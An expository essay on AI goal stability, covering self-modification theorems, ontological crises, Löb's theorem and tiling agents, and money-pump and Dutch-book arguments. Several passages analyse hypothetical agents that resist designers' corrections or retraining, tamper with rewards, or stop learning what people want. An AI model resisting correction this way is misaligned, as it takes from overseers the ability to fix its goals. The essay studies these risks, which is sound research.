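According to one theorem, every later version that a realistic agent turns itself into will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard's earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* assumed that an agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The newer theorem holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

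The theorem assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does, not to changes inside it. This excludes some good reasons for changing a goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an agent might want to change its goals so that it always honors contracts, since others may then treat it differently. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems. If refusing would lead to fewer paperclips than obeying, the maximizer should obey. So an agent keeps its goal only when doing so serves that goal best, which is usually the case. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents whose desires are chosen at random. He found no general tendency towards most of the intermediate aims that writers on AI risk expect of nearly all agents, but he did find a bias towards preserving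 their desires.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. Because she no longer has the goal by then, she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it. A critic on LessWrong responds with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that it would be irrational not to press it, because on the first day she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one otherwise.

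The critic seems right about any goal about how the wall will look later. Southan grants that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AIs might protect their goals for other reasons. Whether an AI judges the future by its present goal matters more for predicting what it will do than whether protecting that goal counts as "rational".

### Wanting stability and achieving it

According to Arbital, an agent will want stable preferences if it chooses actions for their consequences and understands how its own code affects the world. To actually have stable preferences, it must also be skilled at modifying itself, or cautious enough to leave itself alone until it is. Everitt and colleagues assume that their agents have this skill, so the agents can make any modification at any time and know what it will do.

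An agent without the skill may still accept an upgrade that could change its goal. Suppose an upgrade would double the robot's yield to 600 coins a year, but carries a 10% risk of scrambling its goal so that it finds none. The expected yield is 540 coins, against 300 without the upgrade, so the robot should accept. It should accept the same upgrade at any risk below 50%. The robot values the survival of its goal only as a means to getting coins, so it will risk the goal if it expects to gain enough of them. Proving that a smarter successor would share its goal is a further, harder problem.

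So far, people make most of these choices for AI systems. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) treats a system's revision of the standard it uses to judge changes as a separate kind of self-modification. Developers generally set that standard when they change a model's reward or train it on people's ratings of its answers. A model might still try to resist the training, and experimenters have begun to test this.

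### When the goal cannot score the options

The robot can compare these futures only if $U$ can score them. After the prank, $U$ can't score anything that the robot's new model predicts, so neither side of the inequality has a value. $U$ therefore gives the robot no reason to keep $U$ or to give it up. It's also unclear what keeping $U$ would mean, since the robot could leave its scoring rule unchanged and never collect another coin.

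The theorem for realistic agents doesn't fill this gap. Everitt and colleagues define utility functions over histories of actions and percepts (what the agent senses at each step). Like the reward-channel goals that de Blanc rejected, these functions stay defined whatever the agent comes to believe, so their agents cannot have an ontological crisis.

A gap can also be partial. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the agent can score every possible future except a few with a total probability of 10%. Strictly speaking, its expected utility is undefined, because part of the sum is missing. But the missing part can be worth at most 0.1. If the other futures contribute 0.6 when the agent keeps its goal and 0.2 when it changes it, then keeping the goal is better whatever the missing part is worth, because keeping it yields at least 0.6 and changing it yields at most 0.3. An agent that reasons this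 way would stop defending its goal only when the futures it can't score could change which option is better.

When the gap is too large for that, the agent can't choose a translation by trying each one to see which it likes best. The corridor agent's goal was the third of four squares. In the longer corridor, it could aim for the square two steps from the left end or the square one step from the right end. Whichever rule it adopts, it will then approve of having adopted it. Yudkowsky observed that very different utility functions each endorse themselves, and the same is true of translations.

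### Preparing for a shift

An agent that sees the shift coming is in a stronger position because it can still use its goal to decide what to do. If the robot had overheard the prankster, it could have predicted in its old terms that it would end up motionless on the carpet and that the jar would stay empty. It would then have had a reason to write its own translation rule in advance, or to put off the upgrade until it had one. If its designers had offered a rule that it expected to bring in fewer coins, it would have had a reason to stop them from installing it.

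Putting off learning has a drawback for the robot, since a better model of the world might help it find coins. But Everitt and colleagues describe agents that would accept that drawback. Suppose the designers let an agent's utility function change as it learns what people want. A realistic agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because it judges the change by its present utility function, and by that measure it gains nothing from replacing the function. It may also stop exploring its environment if exploring lowers the utility it expects.

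Whether an agent would resist a translation of its goal depends largely on whether it treats the translation as a new goal or as information about the goal it already has. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider someone who believes they love orange juice, then discovers they hate the taste of many brands. One could say that this person was always uncertain how much utility orange juice had, and so had no reason to avoid learning more. An agent that was similarly uncertain about what "coin" refers to might welcome a translation, provided it also took its designers' judgment as evidence.

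An agent has reason to resist an interpretation of its goal only if the goal already rules that interpretation out. The corridor agent has no reason to oppose designers who choose one of its two candidate squares over the other, because both rules picked out the same square in the old corridor. By contrast, a robot that counts anything containing copper as a coin has a strong reason to oppose a translation that leaves out copper wiring.

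The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig doubts that an agent could keep its goal fixed. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, he argues that the usual case for goal preservation wrongly separates what an agent wants from how it understands the world. Even a technical definition depends on other terms. The meter is defined using light, vacuum and the second, and a change in physics could alter what any of them means. As an agent learns, it will therefore reinterpret its goal, perhaps unpredictably. Totschnig also argues that a general AI would understand that a goal has force only if it serves some value, and would drop any goal it found did not. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximizer, but also that we can't expect an AI to serve us loyally forever.

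His point about meaning is a good reason to expect that an agent could keep the wording of its goal and still end up aiming at something else. But an agent that foresees this can prefer some reinterpretations to others and prepare accordingly. His point about validity is weaker, because an agent might understand that its goal serves no deeper value and not care.

### Protecting the wrong goal

The robot doesn't check whether $U$ is the goal its designers meant to give it. If it is, stability helps them, because the robot will protect the goal from pranksters and careless upgrades and translate it carefully. But the robot will protect a mistaken goal just as carefully. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with realistic agents, because designers who discover that they specified the utility function incorrectly will want to change it, and the agent will resist. Their theorem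 also doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the chess program to receive rewards for games it has lost, since its goal was the reward and tampering leaves that goal unchanged.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is a problem for developers who hope to get an AI's goals right gradually. Each revision makes the AI less likely to achieve the goal it has at the time, so a sufficiently smart AI would have a reason to obstruct every revision, including those that would have brought it closer to what the developers wanted.

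An ontological shift can introduce an error and then entrench it. Suppose the robot works out for itself what coins are in terms of particles and arrives at the copper rule. Before that, its goal was undefined and gave it no reason to object to an engineer's help. Afterwards its goal is complete and consistent, and gives it a reason to resist an engineer who wants to exclude copper wire, because under the copper rule the wire makes up most of the coins in the house. Unless the designers have found a way to make the robot accept correction, they should check its translation before it adopts it.

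### Would reflection correct the error?

One might expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to notice flaws in its goals and repair them along with its other flaws. People sometimes change their values after thinking about them. For example, someone who sees no reason to care about slavery, because the victims belong to another group, may decide that it matters. An advanced AI would presumably also notice conflicts among its drives and try to reconcile them, and it would understand what its creators wanted.

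Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would use its current preferences to decide what to prefer in the future, so preferences that start out alien will probably end up alien. They compare this with how people treat evolution. Natural selection shaped us to spread our genes, and we now understand this quite well, but few of us devote our lives to donating sperm or eggs. Most people who want children want a handful they can love. When we try to become better people, we go by what we care about and ignore what evolution selected us for.

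They illustrate the difference between a flaw and a strange goal with an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall. If this AI keeps making wrong and overconfident predictions about biology experiments, it will want to improve, because bad predictions get in the way of almost any goal. If it examines its desire for giant cheesecakes, it will find that having the desire leads to giant cheesecakes, so by its own standards the desire doesn't need repair.

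Reflection could even remove something that people would want an AI to keep. Humans value curiosity for its own sake. An AI might start with a similar impulse and then realize that it is a rough substitute for calculating how useful new information would be. Unless the AI valued the impulse itself, it might replace it with the calculation. An AI that followed Arbital's rule about warmth and moving particles would go on valuing its curiosity under the new description, but this AI has no reason to follow that rule.

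*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, also from the supplement, argues that an AI might reconcile its conflicting values, but would do so using other drives that might be equally strange. A person torn between spite and harmony may choose harmony, but other human feelings help them choose it. An AI might be torn between whatever makes it inflame a user's psychosis and whatever makes it hallucinate. Yudkowsky and Soares add that greater intelligence and discipline would not necessarily make a serial killer kinder.

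They also claim that small differences compound once an AI begins to change itself. They know several people who trace their adult outlook to a particular thought they had one day when they were about six. These people tend to doubt that the thought was inevitable, or that it would have had the same effect two days later. Similarly, a small difference in an AI's early thinking might decide which of its preferences win out. The evidence is thin, since it consists of childhood memories and nobody can test what would have happened otherwise. An AI that returned to the same question many times might also reach the same answer from different starting points. But Herd argues in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* that long chains of reasoning about its own goals are likely to take a language model far outside its training, which is a separate reason to expect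 surprises.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue convincingly against the idea that intelligence by itself leads to good values. Their argument is less convincing for an AI that already has some wish to be what its designers intended, since reflection would then tend to help the designers. They think such a wish is unlikely, because an AI's preferences about its own preferences are no more likely to be kind than its preferences about anything else.

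The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more hopeful about the motives an AI starts with. He points out that natural selection couldn't have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. Language models learn what helpfulness and honesty are early in training, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that these concepts will shape their motives. Carlsmith accepts that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would create a world of almost no value to humans. He therefore wants developers to aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, which he thinks leaves more room for error. But it still seems to him "extremely dangerous" to rely on such refusals from a smarter-than-human AI with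 strange drives.

The Gandhi argument applies less to an AI of the kind Carlsmith describes. Gandhi refuses the pill because he compares the future in which he takes it with the one in which he doesn't. An AI that simply won't deceive its engineers today doesn't have to consider whether letting them retrain it would lead to more deception next year.

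## Why an agent inside its world cannot guarantee its later goals

An agent may want to keep its goal but be unable to guarantee that it will. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agents they modeled would preserve their goals, but those agents knew exactly what every change to themselves would do. An embedded agent, one that is part of the world it models, doesn't know this. It has to judge a future self that may be smarter and may use concepts it doesn't have yet.

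### Too small to start with the truth

Demski and Garrabrant introduce the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. A complete model would also have to contain a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as Emmy.

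Alexei can learn by Bayesian updating. He starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a probability. When he observes some evidence $e$, he changes the probability of each hypothesis $h$ to

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

This rule only moves probability among hypotheses that were on the agent's list from the beginning, so AIXI-atomic could never come to believe in quarks. To go through an unforeseen ontological shift, an agent has to add a new hypothesis to its list, and the rule doesn't cover that.

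An agent can predict well even if none of its hypotheses is true. If it gave some hypothesis a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, its predictions will never score worse than that hypothesis's by more than about 10 bits in total. One bit is the penalty for giving half as much probability to what actually happened. But Demski and Garrabrant list several problems that this bound doesn't rule out, including beliefs that swing back and forth forever and bad estimates of things the agent can't observe directly.

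The swinging is easy to reproduce. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, the agent is 98% sure of the 60% hypothesis. Sooner or later tails will be ten ahead, and the agent will be 98% sure of the 40% hypothesis.

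The poor estimates of unobserved things matter more for goals. An agent has to infer from what it senses whether diamonds or coins are present, so it could predict its webcam's signal nearly as well as the best of its hypotheses and still be wrong about where the diamonds are.

An agent smaller than its world could still have the true hypothesis. As Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge, it might know the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. This agent can't apply Bayes' rule properly either, because if it doesn't know what a hypothesis predicts, it can't tell how much an observation supports it.

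### Monday's plans and Tuesday's

A Bayesian agent can plan on Monday for everything it might observe on Tuesday, and on Tuesday it will still agree with those plans. Demski and Garrabrant say that Bayesian updating is the main way we know to think of an agent as a single agent over time. The standard betting argument for it implies that under any other rule, the agent's actions on Monday will work at least slightly against its actions on Tuesday.

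The loose-change robot might spend Monday clearing a path to the armchair. It expects that if it finds a button beside the chair, someone has been emptying their pockets there and there will be coins under the cushion. On Tuesday it finds a button, but it also thinks for the first time of a child who collects buttons and drops them around the house. It decides to search the child's room instead and pushes the furniture back across the path to get there. The robot wanted coins on both days, but it undid Monday's work because it had changed its mind about what a button meant.

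If the robot had foreseen this reversal on Monday but not the reason for it, it would have had a motive to prevent it, perhaps by jamming the furniture in place. That would have been a mistake, because on Tuesday the robot thought of something it had missed on Monday. Conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves can therefore be a sign of learning as well as damage. The danger is that the earlier self can't easily tell which.

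### A later self as a successor

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so keeping its own goals the same over time is not deeply different from building a successor that shares them. They call this problem robust delegation, which means handing work over to a more capable agent that will reliably pursue the original agent's goals. Royal families face a similar problem when they plan a succession, as do organizations that try to stay true to their purpose.

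The claim that keeping a goal and passing it to a successor are the same problem is most convincing for ontological shifts. As long as an agent's concepts stay the same, it is fair to object that the agent keeps its goal by leaving it alone, whereas a successor has only the goal that its builder manages to write into it. But when the robot's concepts changed, it lost its goal even though the prankster never touched its scoring rule. Someone had to rewrite the goal in terms of particles, just as they would have for a new robot.

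Delegation is also difficult for the agent that receives the goal. Demski and Garrabrant compare its task to helping a toddler achieve his goals. The toddler may be too irrational to have any particular goal, he may think in terms an adult can see make no sense, and the adult could make him seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions. After an ontological shift, an agent has a similar problem in respecting its earlier goal, which it formed when it knew less and expressed in concepts it no longer uses.

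### Trust without prediction

The original agent can't solve the problem by predicting everything its successor will do, because it would already have to be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in a paper summarized in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has done much of the work on this subject. They use the term Vingean reflection for reasoning reliably about a future self under this limit, which requires the agent to trust its later self without knowing in detail how that self will act.

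People often trust a later self or a machine without knowing exactly what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans a route through a new city but not each step, and trusts her later self to handle the details. *Vingean reflection*, a wiki article on LessWrong, describes the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good grounds to believe that it was trying to win and would be good at it.

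Standard expected utility theory can't represent this sort of trust because it assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its future self will choose the best action, it can work out which action that is, so it never has to trust a self whose choices it can't predict. Researchers therefore turned to agents that reason with formal proofs. A mathematician can prove that every even number has some property without checking each one, and an agent might similarly prove that everything its successor does will be safe.

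### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what goes wrong with this plan in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents". These are agents that approve of successors like themselves, so the same design repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose the loose-change robot reasons in a formal theory $T$, whose axioms include basic arithmetic, and takes an action only after proving in $T$ that it is safe. The robot wants to build a faster robot that follows the same rule, also using $T$. Let $\Box P$ mean "$T$ proves $P$".

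1. The robot doesn't know what its successor will do. From the successor's code, it knows only that if the successor takes an action $b$, then $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)$.
2. Before it builds the successor, it has to prove in $T$ that if the successor takes $b$, then $b$ is safe.
3. To get from one to the other, it needs $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)\to\text{Safe}(b)$. In words, if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe.
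4. It needs this for every action the successor might consider, including actions that aren't safe.

The third step is a problem, even though the robot already relies on proofs in $T$ whenever it acts. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if $T$ proves $\Box P\to P$, then $T$ proves $P$. So unless the robot can already prove $P$, it cannot prove that a proof of $P$ would be correct. Take $P$ to be "it is safe to put the cat in the tumble dryer". If the robot could prove that any proof of this statement would be correct, it could prove the statement itself, and would treat drying the cat as safe. If it could prove the same about every statement, it could also prove that 0 equals 1.

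Löb's proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself. $T$ can prove that $L$ is equivalent to "if $L$ is provable, then $P$":

$$L\leftrightarrow(\Box L\to P)$$

The argument also uses three rules about provability. First, if $T$ proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Second, $T$ proves that any provable statement is provably provable. Third, if $T$ proves an implication and its first half, it also proves the second half, and $T$ can prove that this rule holds. Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box P\to P$.

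1. From the equivalence, $T$ proves $\Box L\to(\Box\Box L\to\Box P)$.
2. It also proves $\Box L\to\Box\Box L$, so it proves $\Box L\to\Box P$.
3. By the assumption, it therefore proves $\Box L\to P$.
4. That is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ proves $L$, and hence $\Box L$.
5. From $\Box L$ and $\Box L\to P$, it proves $P$.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same rules appear outside mathematics, in standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. Logics of knowledge usually include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, or $\Box P\to P$ for every $P$. With this axiom, the logic becomes inconsistent once the agent can form sentences like $L$. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem, so Löb's theorem does not rule out reflective agents that reason differently.

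An agent that does use proofs can avoid the contradiction by trusting only a successor with a weaker theory. Given a theory $T_0$, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$. But if the agent rewrites itself once a day, it will reach $T_0$ after a hundred days and be unable to approve another successor this way. Each successor can also prove less than the version before it, even though it was supposed to be more capable.

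James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) avoids the obstacle in a toy case. A program must accept chocolate whenever someone offers it, and may approve a successor only if that successor and every later one will accept chocolate too. A program that requires a proof of this whole claim can't approve a copy of itself. Payor instead calls a program good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it approves is *provably* good in the same sense. The program can easily show that it meets this definition, since it never approves a successor without a proof that the successor is good.

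The change moves the need for trust outside the program. Anyone who believes that the theory proves only true things can go through the chain one program at a time and conclude that they all take the chocolate, but the program can't draw this conclusion itself. Payor says the idea isn't new and calls it brittle. For example, his program rejects a successor that acts on a proof that a proof exists, although that successor seems harmless.

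### Agents that keep their goals and still fail

An agent that trusts its future self too readily may never get anything done. Suppose the robot has to take the full jar of coins to the bank, and any day will do. On Monday it reasons that it can stay at home, because Tuesday's robot will have the same goal and will make sure the jar reaches the bank. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday. If it does this every day, the coins never reach the bank.

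This is the procrastination paradox. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as the opposite danger to the Löbian obstacle, in which agents become inconsistent by trusting the output of their own reasoning because it is theirs. They say that agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend instead to be consistent but wrong. A commenter on *Tiling Agents*, a forum post about this research, concludes that an agent can prove that an action leads to its goal and still not achieve the goal. The paradox arises only if there is always another day. If the bank closes for good on Friday, Friday's robot has to go, so Thursday's robot is right to rely on it.

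The robot's goal is defined, consistent and unchanged on each of those days. The robot meets every requirement of the continuity assumption but is useless as a coin collector.

Löb's theorem can lead even an agent with a good goal to make an obviously bad choice. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent wants as much money as possible and can take either \$5 or \$10. It spends a long time looking for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that \$5 pays more, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets nothing".

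If $P$ is provable, the agent will find the proof and take the \$5. The first half of $P$ is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement about something that doesn't happen is automatically true. The agent's theory can therefore prove that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable, so the agent takes the \$5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof is valid. The fault is in the agent's method of comparing its options, which it would also have to use when deciding whether to change its goal.

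### Replacing proofs with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation to sketch theorems about agents that maximize expected utility. It defines trust behaviorally, so that one version of an agent trusts a later version if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

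The agents in these theorems follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in. The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If the world rewards only outward behavior, this agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could achieve the same results without doing so. For instance, a robot that planned to rewire its circuits with a soldering iron could instead pretend to use the iron and then behave as if it had.

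Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result, since an agent that has already chosen all its responses never faces a future self it can't predict. They also consider an agent that chooses one response at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This agent can get stuck making bad choices. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and has to press one again. It gets \$10 for two greens, \$5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability $q$, red is worth $5q$ dollars on average and green is worth $10(1-q)$. Red looks better whenever $q$ is above two thirds, so two selves with the same goal can each choose red because each expects the other to.

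The main theorem assumes there are no such traps and shows that the agent won't strictly prefer any self-modification. It also assumes that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent knows how good its best future action will be before it knows what the action is. The paper compares this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it, and acknowledges that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

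The theorem still matters because it shows that an agent can have grounds not to modify itself, even without a proof that it is sound. In a reply to a comment on his *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results look strong enough and more natural. But the agents in these theorems keep the same utility function and starting beliefs throughout, so they never go through an ontological shift. Demski says that handling ontological crises would require a model of where an agent's ontology comes from, and calls his ideas about this "murky and speculative".

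### Testing each change

An agent could also examine each proposed change before accepting it, instead of reasoning about its successors in general. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no automatic check can always give an answer while approving every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it, so either answer is wrong.

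The theorem covers any score that depends only on how a program behaves, provided that some programs score higher than others. How well a program would serve the robot's goal is such a score. Adding random choices to the check doesn't avoid the problem, and hiding the check's code only makes it harder to find a program on which the check fails. If the check required a proof of improvement before approving a change, it would never approve a harmful one, but it would fail to approve infinitely many good ones.

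In practice, engineers test programs with a time limit. A computer can then find every improvement on a finite list of candidates, but it can measure improvement only within that limit. Moser and colleagues give an example that works out as follows for ten tasks. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count. Each new version solves one more task quickly but can no longer solve another that the old version solved slowly. After five updates, all of which passed the test without anyone trying to cheat, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5.

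In the same example, a test with a longer time limit would have shown the loss, so the paper recommends running one from time to time. It also points out that the theorem doesn't apply to a check that consults a human, because such a check isn't a computer program. The result therefore limits automation more than human oversight, although people aren't necessarily reliable judges.

### How much a missing proof matters

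The Löbian obstacle doesn't imply that agents will lose their goals. The robot may be unable to prove that tomorrow's robot will act well, even if it will. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behavior entirely on proofs, and Moser and colleagues say that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement. Engineers who assume that everything $T$ proves is true can show that a successor using $T$ is safe, even though a robot that uses $T$ can't.

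In the derivation, the first robot can't prove that its successor's actions will be safe, even though "safe" means the same thing to both robots and neither is ever without a goal. The obstacle therefore has little to do with gaps in coherence either. The first robot would face the same difficulty if it cared only about how its successor behaved after a certain date, so anyone who requires such a proof before accepting an AI should worry as much about endpoint preservation as about continuity.

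The number of changes an agent makes is a better reason for concern. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting the robot's goal, and nothing repairs it. After 100 rewrites, the chance that the goal is corrupt is about 1%, which its owner might accept. After 10,000, it is 63%. If engineers examine the robot after every 100 rewrites and restore its goal whenever they find it corrupt, the chance stays at about 1% at each examination, however long the robot runs. This works only if their test detects the error, the robot lets them correct it, and the robot can't do anything irreversible between examinations.

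## What inconsistent preferences cost while they last

Engineers who inspect a robot only occasionally may find that its preferences were inconsistent for some of the time between inspections. How much harm this did depends on what the robot was doing. Decision theorists' standard measure of the harm is how much a clever trader could take from the agent while its preferences are inconsistent.

### The money pump

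Suppose the loose-change robot is halfway through adopting the copper rule, so it compares some jars by weighing their copper and others by counting their coins. Jar A holds 20 coins, jar B holds 30, and jar C holds 10 coins and a heavy coil of copper wire. The robot prefers B to A because B has more coins, C to B because C has more copper, and A to C because A has more coins.

The robot owns jar A and some spare coins. A trader offers it B in exchange for A and one coin. The robot accepts because the upgrade is worth more to it than a coin. The trader then offers C for B and a coin, and A for C and a coin, and the robot accepts both times. After three trades, it has jar A again and three fewer coins. After 30 trades, it still has jar A and has lost 30 coins. Philosophers call this a money pump.

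The robot's total loss is the fee multiplied by the number of trades, so it depends on how long the inconsistency lasts and how often someone offers a trade. With a one-coin fee and one trade a minute, the robot would lose 30 coins in half an hour and, if it had enough coins, 525,600 in a year. If nobody offered it a trade during that half hour, it would lose nothing, even though its preferences would form the same cycle.

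This pump also relies on the robot judging each offer without looking ahead. Suppose the robot knew that there would be only three offers and that refusing one would end the trading. It could foresee that buying C would lead it to swap back to A. It prefers B to A, so it would buy B and stop, having spent one coin on a jar it likes better. But foresight doesn't always protect an agent. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money pumps meant to work on agents that know every offer in advance.

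### Changing your mind between bets

A bookmaker can exploit inconsistent beliefs in a similar way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent is 51% sure that a statement is true and 51% sure that it is false. It will pay 51 cents for a bet that pays \$1 if the statement is true, and the same for one that pays \$1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the agent spends \$1.02 to get \$1. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent but together certain to lose money.

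A diachronic Dutch book spreads the bets over time, so it can catch an agent whose beliefs are consistent at every moment. Talbott (2001), in the same *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example whose figures fit the robot's search of the armchair. On Monday the robot thinks there is a 20% chance of finding a button beside the chair. It also thinks that if there is a button, there is a 50% chance of coins under the cushion. By Bayes' rule, finding a button on Tuesday should leave it 50% sure of the coins. But the robot will in fact be 60% sure, and a bookmaker knows this. He arranges three bets, each at a price the robot considers fair at the time:

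1. On Monday, the robot pays 2 cents for a bet that pays 10 cents if there is a button.
2. Also on Monday, the robot sells the bookmaker a bet for 50 cents. It must pay him \$1 if there are both a button and coins, and it returns his 50 cents if there is no button.
3. On Tuesday, if there is a button, the robot pays 60 cents for a bet that pays \$1 if there are coins.

The robot's gains and losses, in cents, are as follows:

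| | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No button | −2 | 0 | no bet | −2 |
| Button and coins | +8 | −50 | +40 | −2 |
| Button but no coins | +8 | +50 | −60 | −2 |

The bookmaker has to know on Monday which way the robot's beliefs will depart from Bayes' rule. If he expected 60% and the robot turned out to be only 40% sure, he couldn't complete the book. So when an ontological shift surprises everybody, nobody can set up the bets beforehand. The prankster who upgraded the robot, however, might have known enough to do so.

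Philosophers disagree about how much diachronic Dutch books prove. Bas van Fraassen used one to defend a principle called Reflection, which roughly requires your beliefs today to match the beliefs you expect to have later. But if you expect to take a drug tonight that will convince you that you can fly, you shouldn't start believing it this afternoon. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* accepts that counterexamples defeat Reflection, which suggests that arguments of this type can reach false conclusions. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues instead that people who violate Reflection don't face a sure loss, properly defined.

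A change of goal can also waste money. Suppose the robot wants coins on Monday and buttons on Tuesday. On Monday it pays a dollar to swap a bag of buttons for a bag of coins, and on Tuesday it pays another dollar to swap back. It now has the bag it started with and two dollars less, which it could have spent on coins on Monday or buttons on Tuesday. But this happens only once for each change of goal, whereas a robot with cyclic preferences loses money on every trade for as long as the cycle lasts.

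A robot that foresaw the change would make Monday's swap only if it could also stop itself from reversing it on Tuesday. It might pay for a lock on the bag. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, discuss this kind of payment by someone who expects their preferences to reverse when they think of a new possibility. They say that a bookmaker can't construct a traditional Dutch book against this person, but that the person will still pay to restrict their own later choices.

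Such payments can be sensible. A father who remembers the sleepless nights might have a vasectomy so that he can't give in to a later wish for another child. But if your later self will differ from you only in having thought of more possibilities, you would be paying to make the decision with less information, which Steele and Stefánsson think could be irrational. Their argument excludes experiences that transform a person's fundamental values. An ontological crisis might be such an experience, in which case the robot on Monday would have no obvious reason to defer to the robot on Tuesday.

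### Whether a capable agent must be consistent

Many writers on AI safety have concluded from arguments like these that advanced agents will maximize expected utility. They reason that an agent that doesn't do so will choose strategies that are worse by its own standards, and that an advanced agent won't choose such strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem supports the first premise.

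The best-known candidate is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions, including completeness and transitivity. That theorem isn't about exploitation. The Dutch book theorems are, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem, which is about choosing actions based on observations, comes closer, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

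Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and will prefer either pot if you add a dollar to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but may still have none if you offer a dollar with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The robot could easily have one during an ontological shift. Suppose it can choose between a jar of 30 coins and a box of foreign tokens that its new model doesn't yet classify. It has no preference between them, and still has none if you take a coin out of the jar.

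The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. A trader offers the robot the box for the jar of 30 coins, and since the robot has no preference between them, it might accept. The trader then offers it a jar of 29 coins for the box, and if it accepts again, it has traded 30 coins for 29.

Thornley points out that the robot's preferences never force it to make these trades. It can protect itself with a simple policy of never taking an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the jar of 30 coins, it will refuse the jar of 29 and keep the box. It loses nothing by refusing, since it didn't prefer the jar of 29 to the box.

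Thornley argues that the policy can't force the robot to act against its preferences in any other case, provided that the robot's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the robot turned down A earlier and now has to choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A, but the robot likes C even less than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. The robot must therefore have turned down A for a choice between two worse options, which an agent that looks ahead wouldn't have done.

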